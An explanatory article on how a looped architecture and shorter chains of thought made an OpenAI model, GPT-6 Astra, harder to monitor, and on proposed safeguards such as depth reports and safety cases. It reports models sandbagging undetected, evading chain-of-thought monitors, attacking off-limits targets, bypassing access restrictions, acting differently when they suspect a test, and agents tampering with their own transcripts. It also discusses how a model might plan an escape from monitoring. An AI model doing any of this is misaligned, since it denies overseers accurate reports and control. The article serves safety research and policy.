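Astra's monitorability fell even when OpenAI had not told it to evade monitors. The most striking numbers came from tests in which it had been told to, and OpenAI says in its summary that the concerns about monitoring are largely based on those tests.

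### When OpenAI told Astra to hide its reasoning

A model that can shape its chain of thought on request might also shape it to mislead. OpenAI therefore measures controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as an instruction to write only in lower case. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly, so it evidently hadn't needed the text to find the answer.

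In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a target that was off limits, and a monitor that read its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the prompt added that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and carried out some attacks with no written reasoning. A monitor that also read Astra's actions still caught every attack.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to catch because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a real mistake. OpenAI told the models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to evade detection. A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging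 in secret.

Astra did much worse at hiding longer reasoning. The researchers gave it mathematics problems that it normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly during a programming task. A monitor with access to everything always noticed. This is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long calculations in unrelated text. But the monitor was looking for mathematics unrelated to the task, so the test doesn't show whether it would notice a model that wrote down only the innocent parts of a plan, such as file names or a timetable, and left out what they were for.

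### Better behaviour, measured partly by reading

In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaves less than Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought (750–1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Same kind of test, run by the UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
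| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard cybersecurity task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

For the last row, OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra's case. If the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's (34 / 73 ≈ 0.47), Astra might be no better behaved. That would be a big difference in detection, and several of the other tests favour Astra based on what it did, so the improvement is probably real. But its size is less certain than the 53% drop in flags suggests.

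Astra may also behave well because it recognises tests. In the simulated coding tasks, it wrote that it might be in an evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when the tasks where either model wrote this were excluded. But the remaining tasks may include some that the models recognised as tests without saying so, which a reading of Claude's activations has suggested is possible. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about possibly being evaluated in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its brief tests were not substantial evidence either way.

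In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In a subset of runs, its chain of thought showed that it always considered what it was allowed to do, and often went beyond it anyway. The chain of thought also showed that Astra frequently suspected it was in a simulation, so the testers don't know whether it would do the same to real targets. They would not have learned either of these things from its actions alone.

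### Did the architecture cause the fall?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability. The Stack, in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, presents this as a broader claim, that architecture didn't make Astra harder to monitor. A model can become harder to monitor because it controls its text better or because it needs less text. OpenAI's statement is about the first cause, but most of the fall in monitorability in the tests without evasion came from shorter chains of thought.

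Some evidence supports OpenAI's narrower claim. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found that in earlier models it decreased with more training after pretraining. Since a model normally keeps the same layers throughout this training, the design alone can't explain the rise, although it might affect what the training does. OpenAI is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, such as rewarding Astra for writing it in a particular way.

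However, OpenAI found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a chain of thought. Looping could plausibly improve that ability, but so could a larger model or better training, and no public experiment separates these causes. The architecture may have contributed to the fall in monitorability, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

### What developers gain

Kahn reports that studies have found looped models matching standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. *SMELT*, which carefully matched looped and standard models, estimated a much smaller saving in training, of 6.8% to 18.0%. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that running layers twice takes nearly twice as much computation as running them once. The clearer saving is in memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, runs the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth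 of a 44-layer model without the extra storage.

Writing less also saves time, since a model generates word pieces one at a time. Kahn mentions another commercial advantage, which is that competitors who train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's written reasoning can't copy steps the stronger model never writes. A developer may therefore have a reason to keep reasoning out of text even if doing so doesn't make the model more capable.

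### The fear of a race

Many researchers who objected to Astra worried less about Astra itself than about the models that might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence so much that the chain of thought became useless for monitoring.

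Competition can push any developer to move reasoning out of text, whatever its intentions, because the developer keeps the gain in speed or ability while everyone shares the added risk. Each step can also look harmless compared with the one before. If every generation were at most twice as deep as the last, three generations could multiply the depth by eight. Pachocki's comparison avoids this problem only if OpenAI keeps GPT-4 as the reference point.

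Little is publicly known about what other developers plan. The Turkish news site Mynet reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. Mynet took this from TechCrunch, which took it from The Information. Such discussions don't show that either company is close to using the technique.

Readable reasoning has already been valuable. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the agents' chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct how they had attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt, who worked on that investigation, says the agents also tampered with their own transcripts. Agents that could reason at length in activations might have made up a more convincing record without revealing the planning in their text.

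It's unclear how much more depth this would take. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a model needn't plan a whole escape silently, only how to get some space to think without a monitor. By the post's guess, twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust plan of that kind, but 10 or 20 times might be enough. The post cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on a set of sabotage tests. Both estimates are speculative, and repeated layers may help less than new ones.

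### Looping as ordinary depth

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" in a shorter note. Like every transformer, a looped one computes in activations before it writes the next word. More passes through its layers might let it write fewer intermediate steps, but so would making an ordinary model larger.

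Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* recounts that GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and nobody objected that the extra layers hid reasoning. If a model with 64 layers is acceptable, one that runs 32 layers twice seems acceptable too.

Raschka seems right about models of equal depth, but a looped model is easier to make deeper. Adding layers to an ordinary model means training a larger one, which is slow and expensive. A developer can train a looped model with a few passes and then try running it with more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts Raschka's argument but still considers looped models more worrying for this reason.

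The number of passes may have practical limits. The largest published looped models make only two to four. Astral Codex Ten gives another reason to expect models to keep using chains of thought for a while. Models learn much of their reasoning from human text, and there is no comparable body of examples of thinking in vectors. These limits make it less likely that developers will soon rush to hundreds of passes, but a better training method could remove them.

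### Is written reasoning worth protecting?

Written reasoning may become less useful even if no developer adopts latent reasoning. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" and says it is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The UK AI Security Institute could generally follow Astra's written reasoning, but found its style compressed, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models.

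Some people argue that latent reasoning could be safer. A reasoning model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought and its answers. If developers train it to give polite, unobjectionable answers, its written reasoning may become polite and unobjectionable too, regardless of what the model is computing. Latent vectors don't resemble finished answers, so this training might distort them less. A single vector might also hold a whole thought, which a tool such as an activation oracle could describe. An auditor might then learn more from the vectors than from a misleading chain of thought.

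The problem in the first half of the argument is real, but the solution doesn't follow from it. The model would still use the same weights for latent reasoning and for answers, so training on answers could change both. A developer could instead keep the reasoning in words and use separate weights for reasoning and answering. Compressing a thought helps only if someone can decompress it. When researchers applied Coconut to a larger model than GPT-2, they could verify far less of the larger model's latent reasoning.

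Researchers could test the claim by training one model to reason in words and a similar one in vectors, giving both the same training on their answers, and measuring how much each model's reasoning still reveals. Until such an experiment favours vectors, replacing partly readable text with vectors that might become readable later seems unwise.

### Could internal readings replace the text?

OpenAI says that its findings on Astra make it more important to develop ways of auditing models beyond the chain of thought, and that it is looking into monitoring activations. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, wrote that reading the chain of thought "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. The strengths and weaknesses of each method explain why:

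| Method | Cost | What it can detect | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | A second model reads each word once | Anything the model writes | Misses whatever the model leaves out or disguises |
| Linear probe | Very low, once trained | One property, chosen in advance | May detect a related property, or fail in new situations |
| Jacobian lens | Low, once fitted | Concepts with one-word names | Gives no relations between words, and little in early layers |
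| Activation oracle | A model answers each question | Whatever the auditor asks about | May guess from the question or the nearby text |
| Natural language autoencoder | A model writes about 500 tokens per activation | Any subject, without a question | Often invents details |

An overseer could run a probe on everything and use the slower methods only on what it flags, but would then miss anything the probe doesn't detect.

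A chain of thought also connects ideas over time. It can record that a model found a password, considered whether it was allowed to use it and decided to go ahead. Most readings of internal representations describe one activation or a few neighbouring ones. An auditor can combine them into a sequence but has to infer the connections, which makes it easier to see a plan where there was none.

The results so far suggest that reading a model's internal representations is most useful when its reasoning isn't available as text. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe beat a monitor that read only the agents' actions. But in Cooney and colleagues' test of hidden beliefs, a monitor that read the chain of thought beat the detectors that didn't. Neither study shows how well probes would work on a model like Astra, which writes some of its reasoning and omits the rest.

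Written reasoning also helps researchers check their readings. In the blackmail test, they knew that the autoencoder had missed some of Claude's suspicion because Claude had written it down. If models stopped writing down such thoughts, researchers would have fewer examples for training a probe or discovering that it fails. They would have to rely more on interventions and on model organisms, whose known flaws may not resemble those that arise naturally.

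An auditor also needs the model's weights or the developer's cooperation to read activations. Outside users of OpenAI's models already see only summaries of the reasoning, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. Moving from text to activations would therefore make outsiders depend even more on what developers choose to share.

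### From a joint warning to a safety case

In July 2025, Korbak and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published a joint paper on monitoring. They called readable reasoning a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to study how to preserve it, as Hashim recounts. Pachocki was a co-author, according to Gizmodo. The recommendation is voluntary and requires little of developers, which probably helped competitors agree on it. It sets no limit on how much monitorability a developer may give up for a better model.

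Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a stricter use of the text. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz's version has two parts, which a developer would have to establish for each dangerous act, such as a model copying itself out of the company's servers:

1. The model can't do it without a chain of thought.
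2. If the model uses its chain of thought to do it, a monitor will notice.

This doesn't require the chain of thought to be a complete or accurate account of the model's reasoning. The chain of thought can omit some reasoning, as long as the model can't use the omitted reasoning to do anything catastrophic.

Both parts are difficult to test. For the first, researchers must stop the model from reasoning in its answer but let it write meaningless filler, since filler can help a model compute. For the second, they should give the model more and more help with evading the monitor, up to reinforcement learning against it. Schulz cites experiments in which models evaded the monitor completely after enough of that training. Schulz argues that if the developer relies on monitoring during normal use, a single prompt that lets the model evade the monitor invalidates the case, because the model might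 come across that prompt.

By this standard, Astra's results are mixed. It can sandbag on multiple-choice questions without revealing this in its text, so a safety case can't rely on the chain of thought to rule out sandbagging. The results on the secret mathematics problems are more encouraging, because Astra needed written reasoning to solve them and the monitor always noticed. But OpenAI tested this by giving Astra instructions, and Schulz would want much stronger attempts at evasion. The first part also becomes harder to establish as models can do more without written reasoning.

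### Depth reports and stress tests

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies for three things:

- **Depth reports.** Companies would publish the opaque serial depth of their models, or equivalent information about the architecture, and an outside organisation would verify it.
- **Stress tests.** Researchers would try to make models hide their reasoning, first with a simple prompt, then with optimised prompts and finally with fine-tuning. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run tests of their own.
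- **A published policy.** Each company would explain which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would change its mind and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

The reports would appear roughly every six months and cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only internally. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a design is easier to abandon early on.

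The obvious drawback is that companies would have to share some trade secrets. To limit this, Redwood Research suggests that verifiers could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims, without examining the architecture. A company could also state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. Pachocki's "factor of two" is a similar comparison, but it is relative to GPT-4, whose depth OpenAI hasn't published, so nobody outside the company can use it to calculate the actual depth.

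Depth is also a poor measure of unreadable communication between agents that exchange vectors. If one agent passes stored activations to another, they could exchange a lot of unreadable information with hardly any increase in depth. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to disclose such channels separately. It also suggests tracking whether a new design improves performance without a chain of thought more than it improves performance overall. This seems the most useful measurement, because it would detect silent reasoning from any cause, including the causes that OpenAI considers responsible for Astra's results.

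OpenAI already does some of what has been proposed. It published Astra's poor monitorability results, let the UK AI Security Institute test the model, and monitors all of Astra's work with tools. It also says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't give the limit in the card, so outsiders can't check whether a future model exceeds it.

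The British government has taken part in testing but has not imposed a standard. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was too early to tell whether Astra's results were the start of a trend, The Stack reports. The Stack also suggests that European organisations could have trouble using Astra, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. But a log can record what a system did without recording why, so the logging rule does not require readable reasoning.

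Kokotajlo has asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, and Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, has called for shared limits on how unmonitorable a model may be. If the limit were on depth, meaning the number of operations a model performs in a row without passing through words, companies would first have to agree on how to count them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold of 100,000 operations, proposed by the researcher Fabien Roger. Roger counts about 400 operations in one pass of GPT-3, so a model of that depth could make 250 passes before reaching the threshold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count up to 11,662 in one pass of Gemma 3 27B, which would allow only eight passes.

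Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a limit anywhere near this high would help. Experts in complexity theory told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. On that view, even a few hundred layers between one written word and the next would be too many.
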